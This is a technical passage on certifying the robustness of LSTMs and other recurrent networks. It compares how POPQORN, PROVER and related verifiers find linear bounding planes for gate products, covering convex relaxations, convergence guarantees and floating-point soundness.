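The convex envelope is the pointwise maximum of these two planes, which meet along the line $x+y=0$ through the centre. Both planes, and every weighted average of them, have height −1 along that line. The surface integrates to zero over the square, which has area 4, so each of these planes leaves a volume of 4 between itself and the surface. No plane below the surface can leave less, because $xy$ equals −1 at the opposite corners $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so the plane's height at their midpoint, the centre, is at most −1.

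Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on $xy+x+y$. This equals $(x+1)(y+1)-1$, so its true minimum is −1. Replacing $xy$ with the plane $-x-y-1$ cancels the other terms and gives a bound of exactly −1. Replacing it with $x+y-1$ gives $2x+2y-1$, whose minimum is −5. The average of the two planes is the constant −1, and replacing $xy$ with that gives $x+y-1$, whose minimum is −3.

For other expressions, a different plane wins:

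| Expression | True minimum | Bound from $-x-y-1$ | Bound from $x+y-1$ | Bound from the equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy+x+y$ | −1 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| $xy-x-y$ | −1 | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| $xy$ | −1 | −3 | −3 | −1 |

Each plane is exact for one expression and loose for the other two. A general formula shows why. Suppose the rest of the calculation adds $px+qy$ to the product, and let $r_x$ and $r_y$ be half the width and half the height of the rectangle. The lower bound is then

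$$P(x_m,y_m)+p\,x_m+q\,y_m-|A+p|\,r_x-|B+q|\,r_y .$$

The volume determines only the first term. The last two depend on how well the tilt of the plane cancels the other terms in the expression. The volume measures the average gap over the rectangle rather than the worst point, which is what a certificate depends on.

Gate products behave the same way. For the ranges above, the true minimum of $\sigma(x)\cdot y-0.5y$ is −0.381. The plane with $A=0$ gives exactly this value, while the plane with $A=0.105$, which has the same volume, gives −0.80.

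There is also no reason to expect an arbitrary choice between tied planes to work well. For $xy$ the crease passes through the centre of every rectangle, so there are always two planes to choose from. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* notes that their volumes are equal and uses the one it derived first. Lin and colleagues show two pairs of planes with equal volume, only one of which leads to a certificate, and add the surface area of the enclosed region to the quantity they minimise.

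For a single product $xy$ and any $p$ and $q$, some mixture of the envelope's two planes gives the exact minimum of $xy+px+qy$. This follows from the minimax theorem, because the envelope is the larger of the two planes. The guarantee does not extend to a network, which has many products whose errors interact, but the single-product result explains why mixing planes by gradient descent can help even when every plane is already optimal by volume.

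### When a tighter enclosure gives a weaker proof

The planes in these examples have equal volume, but a relaxation with a smaller volume can also give a worse certificate. The clearest evidence for this comes from feed-forward networks, where the enclosures are lines and the volume is an area.

*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) works through a small network with two sigmoid units whose pre-activations lie between −2 and 2. The two lines that enclose the smallest area are parallel, with a slope of 0.204 and a vertical gap of 0.055. With these lines, the margin can be as low as −0.079, so the robustness proof fails. The tangents at the two ends of the interval enclose about six times the area, but they put the margin between 0.177 and 5.817, which proves robustness.

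The tangents work better because they are exact where the sigmoid takes its lowest and highest values. The lines with the smaller area stay close to the curve on average but overshoot by about 0.05 at both ends. They are also nearly twice as steep, so the bound varies more with the input.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared VeriNet, which minimises the area, with DeepCert, which chooses its lines differently. VeriNet certified a larger average radius on 13 of 20 networks and DeepCert on the other 7, with differences of less than 3%. Xiao and colleagues found larger differences on three six-layer networks, each tested with three norms. VeriNet's average certified radius was 7% to 16% smaller than DeepCert's in all nine cases. With seven or eight layers, VeriNet's was slightly larger. These averages cover only ten images per network, so they don't show a trend with depth, but they show that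 a smaller area can come with a smaller certified radius.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish between neuron-wise tightness, which is how closely a relaxation fits one non-linear function, and network-wise tightness, which is how tight the final output bounds are. Finding the tightest relaxation for the whole network is a non-convex optimisation problem, so it is hard to solve exactly. They avoid having to solve it for networks whose weights are all non-negative. In such a network every output rises with every input, so the extreme values occur at the ends of the intervals, and lines that are exact there are optimal. LSTMs usually have weights of both signs, so this solution doesn't apply to them.

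### The convex relaxation barrier

A verifier could keep the whole region between a non-linear function's convex and concave envelopes instead of choosing a single bounding line or plane. No convex relaxation is tighter for one such function considered alone. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much this would improve verification of feed-forward ReLU networks.

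For a ReLU unit whose interval crosses zero, the region is a triangle, which the verifier can describe with three linear inequalities. Salman and colleagues solved linear programmes for the lowest and highest value of every hidden unit, then another for each rival label. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. Salman and colleagues also ran a fast method for comparison, which uses one lower and one upper line per unit. The table gives results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on MNIST in three ways. The attack column includes images that the network misclassified without any perturbation.

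| Training | $\epsilon$ | Errors found by attack | Not certified by best single-neuron relaxation | Not certified by fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 13.4% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first two rows, the best relaxation closes only about 18% of the gap between the fast method and the attack. Across all networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, it closes between 3% and 36%. The remaining gap is not entirely due to weak attacks. On the normally trained network in the table, an exact solver with a one-hour limit left only 48.7% of images uncertified, so the relaxation failed to certify many images that are robust.

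Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that relaxes each non-linear function separately over its pre-activation bounds, however well the method chooses its lines. It matters less for networks trained for certification, where the gap is already small.

Later work showed that the barrier depends on how the relaxation is set up. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduces a tighter relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time, and its fast algorithm outperforms the best possible method based on the triangle. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that the error of any fixed convex relaxation, even one that handles many neurons jointly, can be made arbitrarily large by choosing a suitable ReLU network. The result extends to sigmoid and tanh. This worst-case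 result doesn't predict the error on a particular trained network, but it means that no fixed convex relaxation can be complete by itself.

The definition of the barrier in Salman and colleagues also covers functions of two variables, so the barrier applies to gate products too. Their experiments used only ReLU, however, and the possible gain may differ for an LSTM. The best pair of lines around a ReLU unit encloses at most twice the area of the triangle. On every rectangle, the best pair of planes around $xy$ encloses three times the volume between the two envelopes. A verifier that uses one plane on each side may therefore gain more from a better relaxation of products than the ReLU results suggest, although a smaller volume does not guarantee a better certificate.

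Other features of an LSTM could lower its ceiling. Errors can build up from step to step, which Salman and colleagues also mention as a risk for recurrent networks. Relaxing a gate product also loses information about how its two factors are related, a loss that cannot occur with a function of one variable. Both factors usually depend on the same earlier state and input frame, but the rectangle allows every combination of their values. For example, if $x$ and $y$ were always equal, $xy$ could never be negative, yet even the exact convex envelope over $[-1,1]^2$ allows it to fall to −1.

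## Finding the planes by gradient descent

POPQORN, the first verifier that could certify LSTMs and GRUs, uses gradient descent to search for the bounding planes of each gate product. Ryou and colleagues object that this search takes a lot of computation and is not guaranteed to converge or find the best plane. A poorly tilted plane weakens the certificate, but the certificate can be false only if a plane crosses the surface it is supposed to bound.

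### The search for one plane

Let $f$ be a gate product on the rectangle $R$ that the bounds on $x$ and $y$ define. A lower plane has three unknown coefficients and must satisfy

$$Ax+By+C\le f(x,y)\quad\text{for every }(x,y)\text{ in }R.$$

Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, list POPQORN among the verifiers that measure tightness by volume. Minimising the volume means making the plane as high as possible at the centre $(x_m,y_m)$, so the problem is

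$$\max_{A,B,C}\; Ax_m+By_m+C$$

subject to that constraint. For an upper plane, the inequality is reversed and the height at the centre should be as small as possible.

The objective is simple, but the constraint has to hold at infinitely many points. The horizontal plane at the product's lowest value is always valid, so a search can start from that plane and improve it by tilting.

For any given tilt, the best lower plane is the one that just touches the surface. Its height at the centre is

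$$H(A,B)=\min_{(x,y)\in R}\big[f(x,y)-A(x-x_m)-B(y-y_m)\big].$$

If the plane touches the surface at a single point $(x^*,y^*)$, the gradient of $H$ is $(x_m-x^*,\;y_m-y^*)$. When this point is to the right of the centre, reducing $A$ lowers the plane there and leaves room to raise it at the centre.

For $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ with $x$ between −2 and 2 and $y$ between −1 and 1, the horizontal plane has height −0.881 and touches the surface at the corner $(2,-1)$, so the gradient is $(-2,1)$. A step of size 0.1 gives $A=-0.2$ and $B=0.1$, and the plane can then rise to −0.431 at the centre. The best possible height there is −0.381, so one step closes 90% of the gap.

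This simplified search adjusts two coefficients and computes the third. *DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) reports that POPQORN finds all three by gradient descent. DIFFRNN is a verifier that builds on POPQORN to compare two similar networks.

### Following a bound through one LSTM step

Back-substitution through an LSTM works as it does in a plain network, except that each step contains three products. Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on the score $F_j$ after the last step, $N$. Let $w_r$ be the weight that the output layer gives to hidden unit $r$, and let $y^o$, $y^f$, $y^i$ and $y^c$ be the pre-activations of the output gate, forget gate, input gate and candidate. Then

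$$F_j=\sum_r w_r\,\sigma(y^o_r)\tanh(c_{N,r})+b_j .$$

The first product combines the output gate with the cell state. The verifier replaces it with its lower plane if $w_r$ is positive and its upper plane if $w_r$ is negative:

$$F_j\ge\sum_r w_r\big(A^o_r\,y^o_r+B^o_r\,c_{N,r}+C^o_r\big)+b_j .$$

The pre-activation $y^o_r$ is already linear in the current frame and the previous hidden state. The cell state is not, and it now has the coefficient $\kappa_r=w_rB^o_r$. Its definition contains the other two products, the forget gate with the old cell state and the input gate with the candidate. The sign of $\kappa_r$ determines which planes replace them:

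$$\kappa_r c_{N,r}\ge\kappa_r\big(A^f_r y^f_r+B^f_r c_{N-1,r}+C^f_r\big)+\kappa_r\big(A^i_r y^i_r+B^i_r y^c_r+C^i_r\big).$$

After the verifier substitutes the definitions of the four pre-activations, the bound is linear in $x_N$, $h_{N-1}$ and $c_{N-1}$. If there is only one step, the two states are the fixed starting states, and Hölder's inequality gives the final number.

With more steps, the old cell state affects the score along two paths. One is direct, through the forget gate, with coefficient $\kappa_rB^f_r$. The other goes through the old hidden state, since $h_{N-1}$ is itself a product of an output gate and $\tanh(c_{N-1})$. Let $\mu_r$ be the total coefficient of $h_{N-1,r}$ and $\bar B^o_r$ the slope, in the direction of the cell state, of the plane that encloses this earlier product. The total coefficient of $c_{N-1,r}$ is then

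$$\kappa_rB^f_r+\mu_r\bar B^o_r .$$

The verifier adds the two parts before it chooses planes for the forget and input products at step $N-1$, so effects with opposite signs can partly cancel.

Ko and colleagues derive bounds for GRUs in the same way. A GRU also has three products per unit, since two gates each multiply the old state and the complement of one of them multiplies the candidate state.

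### Six planes per unit and time step

Every product needs an upper and a lower plane, because the sign of its coefficient can differ from one back-substitution to the next. An LSTM with $s$ units and $N$ frames therefore requires up to $6sN$ searches, one for each plane. With 32 units, that is 768 planes for 4 frames and 2,688 for 14. The number is slightly lower in practice because the initial cell state is normally fixed, so its product with the forget gate varies in only one factor. If the attacker can change only one frame, the steps before it need no planes.

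The verifier also has to run the searches in order. The planes for the forget and input products depend on the ranges of $y^f$, $y^i$, $y^c$ and the old cell state. The verifier uses these planes to find the range of the new cell state by back-substitution, and it needs that range before it can enclose the product of the output gate and the tanh of the new cell state. It can reuse the planes in every later pass because they don't depend on which later quantity it is bounding. However, each trial value of $\epsilon$ in the binary search for a certified radius requires a new set.

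Ko and colleagues ran the LSTM experiments on 16 Tesla K80 GPUs, so the 4 hours for 1,000 inputs with 4 frames come to about 4 GPU-minutes per input, and the day for 14 frames comes to about 23. All their other experiments together took about 10 hours on a single GPU of another type. In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues measured an average running time of 46.78 minutes for POPQORN on an LSTM with 32 units that classifies digits from pen strokes. They too attribute the long running time to the computation needed to approximate the bounding planes.

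### Constants, lines and planes

Ko and colleagues also considered two simpler enclosures that need less searching. One uses horizontal planes, which are constants. The other uses planes that depend on only one of the two variables, so $A=0$ or $B=0$.

Constant bounds discard all information about how the product depends on the input. If the verifier uses them for the last output gate's products, the coefficients are zero, so back-substitution has nothing to substitute and the method reduces to interval arithmetic. Bounding the product with lines preserves its dependence on one of its two variables.

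The table gives the average vertical gap between $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ and the best lower enclosure of each kind, with $x$ between −2 and 2.

| Lower enclosure | $y$ from −1 to 1 | $y$ from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.881 | 0.631 |
| Line in $x$ | 0.527 | 0.277 |
| Line in $y$ | 0.381 | 0.571 |
| Plane | 0.381 | 0.190 |

When $y$ can take either sign, a line in $y$ is as good as any plane by this measure, and it has the simple formula given in the previous section. This case is common for the forget gate, where $y$ is the old cell state. When $y$ is always positive, the line in $x$ is better than the line in $y$, and the plane's gap is almost a third smaller still. A verifier restricted to lines would have to choose between $x$ and $y$ for each product. Even when a line and a plane are equally good by this measure, the plane's extra slope can improve the certificate because it may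 cancel other terms in the bound.

### What POPQORN certified

The unproven estimate of the smallest harmful perturbation in the MNIST experiments is called CLEVER. It divides the margin at the original input by an estimate of how fast the margin can change nearby. For recurrent networks, Ko and colleagues add up one such rate for each frame. If the estimated rates are too low, the result is too large. These are the averages for LSTMs with 4 frames, under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of every frame:

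| Hidden units | Certified radius | CLEVER estimate | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 |
| 64 | 0.0218 | 0.1032 | 0.2893 |
| 128 | 0.0218 | 0.1227 | 0.3303 |

With 32 units, the CLEVER estimate is nearly four times the radius that POPQORN certifies. If the estimate is roughly right here, the certified radius is about a quarter of the true one.

Going from 32 to 128 units raises the estimate by 60% and the attack distance by 30%, but the certified radius by only 8%. The wider networks may be more robust than the certified radius indicates, since the bounds loosen as each pre-activation collects errors from four times as many units. The attack may also be weaker on these networks.

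Ko and colleagues also computed a separate radius for each input position to find out which parts of an input matter most. In a handwritten "4", points near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second had small radii. They also tested an LSTM that classifies questions by the type of answer they ask for. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. These rankings look sensible, but they come from a few examples, and a small radius can also result from loose bounds at that position.

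### What a poor search costs

Convergence is less of a problem than the objection suggests, at least for a single plane. For each fixed point $(x,y)$, the expression inside the minimum that defines $H$ is linear in $A$ and $B$. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so every local maximum of $H$ is a global maximum. Gradient ascent with suitably shrinking steps will therefore approach the best tilt if it finds the true point of contact at each step.

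Ryou and colleagues include the coordinates of the contact point among the problem's unknowns. The problem isn't concave in that form, and a search over all the unknowns together can get stuck. Their search method therefore can't guarantee finding the best solution, but a different method could.

Stopping the search early makes the plane looser but still valid, so any certificate that uses it is still a proof. In the example above, stopping after one step leaves the plane 0.05 lower at the centre than necessary. The looser bound may cause the verification attempt to fail.

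Misjudging the point of contact is more serious. With the tilt $A=-0.2$, $B=0.1$, the expression inside the minimum has two local minima on the edge $y=-1$. One is at the corner $x=-2$, where the value is −0.419, and the other is near $x=0.96$, where it is −0.431. A local search that starts near the corner stops there and sets the plane 0.012 too high. Checking only the four corners gives the same wrong answer. The plane then crosses the surface, and a verifier that uses it could certify an input that is not robust.

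POPQORN's certificates are therefore sound if every final plane satisfies its inequality on the whole rectangle, whether or not the search converged. A verifier can check this separately. Paulsen and Wang estimate the worst violation with a local optimiser, shift the plane by that amount plus a small safety margin, and pass the result to dReal, a solver that can prove inequalities between non-linear functions. dReal divides the rectangle into smaller boxes until it has ruled out a violation in each one. If it can't, the program shifts the plane by another $10^{-6}$ and tries again. Finding and checking a pair of planes typically takes less than a hundredth of a second. Mohammadinejad and colleagues also use dReal to check the bounds in DIFFRNN.

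One experiment suggests that the tightness POPQORN loses to poor planes can be small. Paulsen and Wang tested an LSTM with 64 units that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They took 100 random sentences, dropped the misclassified ones, and allowed each number representing the first word to change by up to 0.04.

| Method | Certified share | Time |
|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | 93% | 1,517 s |
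| LinSyn, with planes checked by dReal | 90% | 1,074 s |
| Separate bounds for each factor, then for their product | 93% | 37 s |

The last method, the general program of Xu and colleagues, does not search for a plane to bound the whole gate product, yet it certified the same share of examples as POPQORN in about a fortieth of the time. Paulsen and Wang explain that treating a gate product as a whole gains little because its two factors have separate inputs.

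The test allowed only the first word to change, and the shares were already 90% or more at the single perturbation size tested, which left little room for better planes to improve them. The result also depends on the gate functions. When Paulsen and Wang replaced the standard ones with the log-log function, another S-shaped curve, bounding the factors separately certified only 16% of the sentences, while LinSyn certified 82%.

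Even a perfect search for planes would leave a large source of error. Mohammadinejad and colleagues built a network that subtracts a recurrent network's output from that of an identical copy, so the result is always 0. POPQORN could not prove an upper bound below 2 for this result. Better planes might lower that bound but could not bring it to 0, because POPQORN relaxes the two copies independently and the errors do not cancel.

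## Finding the planes by linear programming on sampled points

PROVER replaces POPQORN's gradient search with a linear programme on sampled points, then shifts the resulting plane to make it valid on the whole rectangle.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced this technique in image verification to bound how each pixel changes when an image is rotated, moved or resized. Ryou and colleagues applied it to gate products and replaced the iterative search for how far to shift each plane with a formula.

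### The lower hull at the sample mean

Let $f$ be a gate product on the rectangle $R$. To find a lower plane, PROVER draws $n$ points $(x_i,y_i)$ uniformly at random from $R$ and solves

$$\min_{A,B,C}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i,y_i)-(Ax_i+By_i+C)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax_i+By_i+C\le f(x_i,y_i)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The sampled points and the values of $f$ there are fixed, so the problem is a linear program in $A$, $B$ and $C$, and a standard solver finds its global optimum. The objective is the sum of the values $f(x_i,y_i)$, which is the same for every plane, minus $n(A\bar x+B\bar y+C)$, where $(\bar x,\bar y)$ is the mean of the $n$ sampled points. Minimising it therefore makes the plane as high as possible at the sample mean. This is the volume criterion with the sample mean in place of the centre.

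How high the plane can go depends on the sampled points around the mean. Take any non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and satisfy $\sum_i w_i(x_i,y_i)=(\bar x,\bar y)$. A plane $P$ that meets the constraints then satisfies

$$P(\bar x,\bar y)=\sum_i w_i\,P(x_i,y_i)\le\sum_i w_i\,f(x_i,y_i).$$

The lower hull of the sampled surface points is the underside of the smallest convex body that contains them. Its height at the sample mean is the smallest possible right-hand side. By the duality theorem of linear programming, some plane reaches this height, so the programme finds a plane that touches the lower hull at the sample mean.

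Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with one variable. They rotate an image by an angle $\phi$ between 0 and $\pi/4$ and sample the brightness of one pixel at the angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, which gives 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The lower hull is the straight line from the first point to the last, because the other three lie above it. The mean angle is 0.38, and the linear programme returns this line, $1.07-0.90\phi$.

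With two variables, the lower hull usually consists of triangles, and the plane passes through the corners of the triangle at the mean. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) prove that some optimal plane always passes through three sampled points that do not lie on one line, so they don't need a linear programming solver. Their program tries every set of three points, discards planes that lie above any sample and keeps the best of the rest. There are 161,700 sets to try with 100 samples but only 120 with 10. At 10 samples per product, finding all 2,688 planes for an LSTM with 32 units and 14 frames would take about 323,000 trials, which is a small job for a GPU.

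### Lowering the plane by its worst violation

The plane satisfies the constraint at the samples but may cross the surface elsewhere. PROVER therefore computes

$$\Delta=\min_{(x,y)\in R}\big(f(x,y)-Ax-By-C\big)$$

and replaces $C$ with $C+\Delta$. Since the plane touches the surface at one or more samples, $\Delta$ is never positive. The corrected plane lies below the surface everywhere and touches it where the violation was worst. For an upper plane, the inequalities are reversed and the correction raises the plane.

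Consider $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ with $x$ between −2 and 2 and $y$ between −1 and 1, and suppose the only samples are the four corners. Their mean is the centre, and the linear programme reaches a height of −0.381 there, which is also the best that a valid plane can do. Several planes reach this height at the centre, and a solver that returns one through three samples may choose

$$-0.381+0.190x+0.881y.$$

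Along the edge $y=1$, this plane follows the straight line between the ends of the sigmoid. For negative $x$, that line lies above the curve, and the worst violation is 0.041, at $x=-1.07$. After the correction, the plane's height at the centre is −0.422. The corrected bound is valid, but the bad sample has made it looser.

### Where the worst violation can occur

The correction is sound only if $\Delta$ is the true minimum over the whole rectangle. Fermat's theorem on stationary points implies that a differentiable function on a closed rectangle reaches its minimum at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. Only these few places need to be checked.

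For $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$, write $s=\sigma(x)$ and $t=\tanh(y)$. The partial derivatives of the gap between surface and plane are

$$s(1-s)\,t-A\qquad\text{and}\qquad s(1-t^2)-B.$$

On the left and right edges, $s$ is fixed, and setting the derivative in $y$ to zero gives $t=\pm\sqrt{1-B/s}$. On the bottom and top edges, $t$ is fixed, and the condition $s(1-s)=A/t$ gives

$$s=\tfrac12\left(1\pm\sqrt{1-4A/t}\right).$$

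Inside the rectangle both derivatives must be zero. The first condition gives $t=A/(s(1-s))$. Substituting this into the second and multiplying by $s(1-s)^2$ leaves an equation in $s$ alone:

$$s^4-(2+B)s^3+(1+2B)s^2-Bs-A^2=0.$$

A quartic has at most four roots. PROVER evaluates the gap at the roots that correspond to points in the rectangle, at up to eight points on the edges, and at the four corners, so it needs at most 16 evaluations.

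Solving the quartic is often unnecessary. For a lower plane, the gap can have an interior minimum only where the surface does not bend downwards in any direction, which for this product requires $x$ to be positive and $y$ negative. If the rectangle contains no such points, checking the edges and corners is enough. For an upper plane, the quartic matters only if the rectangle includes points where $x$ and $y$ are both positive.

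For $\sigma(x)\cdot y$, the interior of a rectangle never needs to be searched. Subtracting a plane leaves the second derivatives unchanged, so the gap has the same Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) as the surface, and its determinant is negative everywhere. Every interior stationary point is therefore a saddle rather than a minimum or maximum. On the left and right edges, the gap is linear in $y$, so its minimum is at a corner. On the bottom and top edges, the gap is stationary where $s(1-s)=A/y$, which has at most two roots per edge. Including the four corners, at most eight points need to be checked.

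The formula also gives the point of contact, which a local search can miss. In the earlier example with $A=-0.2$ and $B=0.1$, such a search stopped at a corner. On the edge $y=-1$, the condition is $s(1-s)=0.2$. One root is $s=0.724$, which gives $x=0.96$, the true point of contact.

The worked example in Ryou and colleagues appears to contain a misprint. They give the ranges 0.4 to 1.6 for $x$ and −0.79 to 0.62 for $y$, and the lower plane $0.04x+0.46y+0.01$ for $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$. At the corner $x=1.6$, $y=-0.79$, the plane has height −0.29 but the product is −0.55, so the plane is not a lower bound over these ranges. The mistake is probably in the range of $y$. In the network they describe, $y$ is a cell state that always lies between 0.23 and 0.77, and the plane is valid for those values.

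### Branch and bound, and why PROVER can avoid it

Balunović and colleagues could not use a formula like this. The brightness of a pixel in a rotated image is interpolated from neighbouring pixels of the original, so its slope can jump when those neighbours change. A composition of several transformations also has no simple equation for its stationary points.

They bounded the worst violation by branch and bound instead. Let $v$ be the amount by which the plane exceeds the function, and consider a box of parameter values with centre $c$ and side lengths $h_i$. If the slope of $v$ in direction $i$ is never steeper than $L_i$, then everywhere in the box

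$$v\le v(c)+\tfrac12\sum_i L_i h_i.$$

The program repeatedly splits the box with the highest upper bound into smaller ones until the highest bound is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the worst violation found so far. In the rotated pixel example, it finds a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02 and lowers the line by their sum, to $0.97-0.90\phi$.

Later work on images kept this two-step approach. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fits several linear pieces per pixel and uses branch and bound to find how far to shift them. Cohen and colleagues divide the parameter range into equal cells and apply the bound above to all of them at once. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30°, this and their solver-free fitting cut the time per image from 211 seconds to 0.40, while the certified share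 stayed at 98%. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since the older program ran on a CPU and theirs on a GPU.

For gate products, the formula is faster and more precise than these searches because it needs at most 16 evaluations and adds no tolerance to the shift.

### What the convergence theorem promises

Ryou and colleagues call their planes asymptotically optimal. Let $L$ be the volume between the surface and the corrected plane. Their theorem is that for every $\delta>0$ there is a number $N_\delta$ such that, with more than $N_\delta$ samples, $L$ is within $\delta$ of its minimum "with high probability".

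A short argument shows what the theorem depends on. Let $P^*$ be a best valid plane and $P$ the plane from the linear programme before the correction. $P^*$ lies below the surface everywhere, so it also satisfies the constraints at the samples. $P$ must therefore be at least as high as $P^*$ at the sample mean $\bar m$. Let $m$ be the true centre, $g$ and $g^*$ the slopes of the two planes, and $|\Delta|$ the size of the correction. The corrected plane is then lower than $P^*$ at the centre by at most

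$$|\Delta|+(g-g^*)\cdot(\bar m-m).$$

The theorem holds because both terms shrink as the number of samples grows. The first shrinks because uniform samples eventually fill the rectangle, so the plane can violate the bound only slightly between them, provided its slopes stay bounded. The slopes do stay bounded once there are samples on all sides of the centre. The second term shrinks because uniform sampling brings the mean of the samples towards the centre. If the samples clustered in one part of the rectangle, the plane would be optimal for a point other than the centre.

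The correction must also be exact. Balunović and colleagues' original theorem allows an error of $\delta+\varepsilon$, because branch and bound has a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. Ryou and colleagues drop $\varepsilon$, which is valid for their formula as long as the arithmetic is exact.

The theorem doesn't specify $N_\delta$ or how high the probability is, so it implies nothing about any particular number of samples, including the 100 that Ryou and colleagues use in their experiments. With 100 samples, the mean typically misses the centre by about 3% of the rectangle's width and 3% of its height.

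The experiments on images suggest that 100 samples can be enough. Balunović and colleagues varied the number of samples and the tolerance for images rotated by up to 2° and scaled by up to 5%:

| Samples | Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Average distance between lower and upper bound | Certified share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
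| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

The largest improvement comes from reducing the tolerance with the number of samples unchanged, which supports using an exact correction like PROVER's. Both settings change in the last two rows, so the table does not separate their effects. Cohen and colleagues varied only the number of samples and found no major gain beyond 10, even when each linear bound had to cover 6° of rotation. These results may not fully apply to gate products, which are smoother than pixel values but can have much wider ranges in a long sequence, relative to the curvature of the surface.

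The theorem also shows only that the volume converges. The plane may not converge when several planes are optimal. For $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ on the rectangle above, the optimal planes have slopes $A$ between −0.105 and 0.105. A random sample mean almost never falls on the crease of the envelope, so with many samples the linear programme returns a plane close to one of the two extremes. Which extreme depends on which side of the crease the mean falls, and the two sides are equally likely. Two runs with different random samples can therefore produce quite different planes, however many samples they use.

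For an expression such as $\sigma(x)\cdot y-0.5y$, the plane with $A=0$ is exact and both extreme planes are loose. The linear programme then converges to the best volume but gives a bound that is far from the best.

The theorem also gives no guarantee about the certificate for the whole network. In a worked example from Ryou and colleagues, a single LSTM cell with two units receives an input between −1.2 and 1.2, and the margin is the second unit's output minus the first's. The true margin never falls below about 0.10, so the cell is robust. Ryou and colleagues report that their planes are optimal in this example, but the computed lower bound on the margin is −0.11, so the method fails to certify the cell.

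### A bound for a finite grid

If the samples form a regular grid instead of a random set, it is possible to bound the violation in advance. Let the grid include the edges of the rectangle, with spacing $a$ in $x$ and $b$ in $y$. Every point of the rectangle is then within $a/2$ and $b/2$ of a sample, where the gap between surface and plane is not negative. If the slopes of the gap never exceed $L_x$ and $L_y$ in size, then

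$$|\Delta|\le\tfrac12\,(L_x a+L_y b).$$

This is the same reasoning as in branch and bound. Gate products are smooth, so a much tighter bound is available. Inside a grid cell, the plane's height is a weighted average of its heights at the cell's four corners, and none of these is above the surface. The plane therefore cannot exceed the value obtained by bilinear interpolation of $f$ from the corners. The standard error formula for this interpolation gives

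$$|\Delta|\le\tfrac18\,\big(a^2M_{xx}+b^2M_{yy}\big),$$

where $M_{xx}$ and $M_{yy}$ are the largest absolute values of the second derivatives of $f$ in $x$ and in $y$. The plane's own slopes no longer matter.

For $\sigma(x)\cdot y$, $M_{yy}$ is zero and $M_{xx}$ is at most 0.097 times the largest $|y|$. On the rectangle above, a 10 by 10 grid of points has spacing 0.444 in $x$, so the violation is at most 0.0024. For the steepest plane that is optimal on this grid, the true violation is 0.0022, while the bound based on slopes is 0.15.

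The grid's mean is exactly the centre, so the second term in the loss is zero and the corrected plane is within $|\Delta|$ of the best possible height. With 100 grid points, the plane is provably within 0.0024 of the optimum of −0.381. Four times as many points would cut this bound to about a quarter. The theorem for random samples gives no such numerical bound.

The bound weakens on wide rectangles. For $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$, $M_{xx}$ is at most 0.097 and $M_{yy}$ at most 0.77. With 100 grid points on the same rectangle, the violation is at most about 0.007. This bound rises to about 0.09 if both variables range from −4 to 4, a substantial error for a product that lies between −1 and 1. Such wide ranges are most likely late in a long sequence, after errors have built up.

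Once the correction is known, its size is also an upper limit on how much height the plane has lost, provided that the samples have their mean at the centre or the programme maximises the height at the centre directly. If the correction is large, the verifier can add the point of worst violation to the samples and solve the linear programme again.

### Rounding errors

These arguments assume exact arithmetic, but PROVER runs in floating point. Errors in the linear programming solver can only loosen the bound, because the correction turns whatever coefficients the solver returns into a valid plane. Soundness therefore depends on the computation of $\Delta$ and on the back-substitution that follows.

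Small errors in the roots of the quartic have little effect because the gap is flat at a stationary point. An error of $10^{-6}$ in the position changes the computed minimum by only about $10^{-12}$. Missing a root could be more serious. When two real roots nearly coincide, rounding can make them complex, and a program that keeps only real roots would then skip both. Usually, the two roots are a minimum and a saddle about to merge, and the dip between them is so shallow that the remaining candidates include a point almost as low or lower.

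A more basic problem is that a corrected plane has no slack. It touches the surface by design, so even a tiny rounding error in $\Delta$ can push it across. Lowering the plane slightly further than the computation requires would prevent this, and Paulsen and Wang do so before they check their planes with dReal. Ryou and colleagues take a similar precaution in their speech classifier, which takes logarithms of squared quantities. They use a threshold of $10^{-5}$ to keep the lower bound on each square from becoming negative, but they don't describe any comparable slack for the gate planes. The slack would also have to cover the rounding in back-substitution, which grows with the number of operations. The certificates most at risk are those in which the lower bound on the network's margin is barely above zero.

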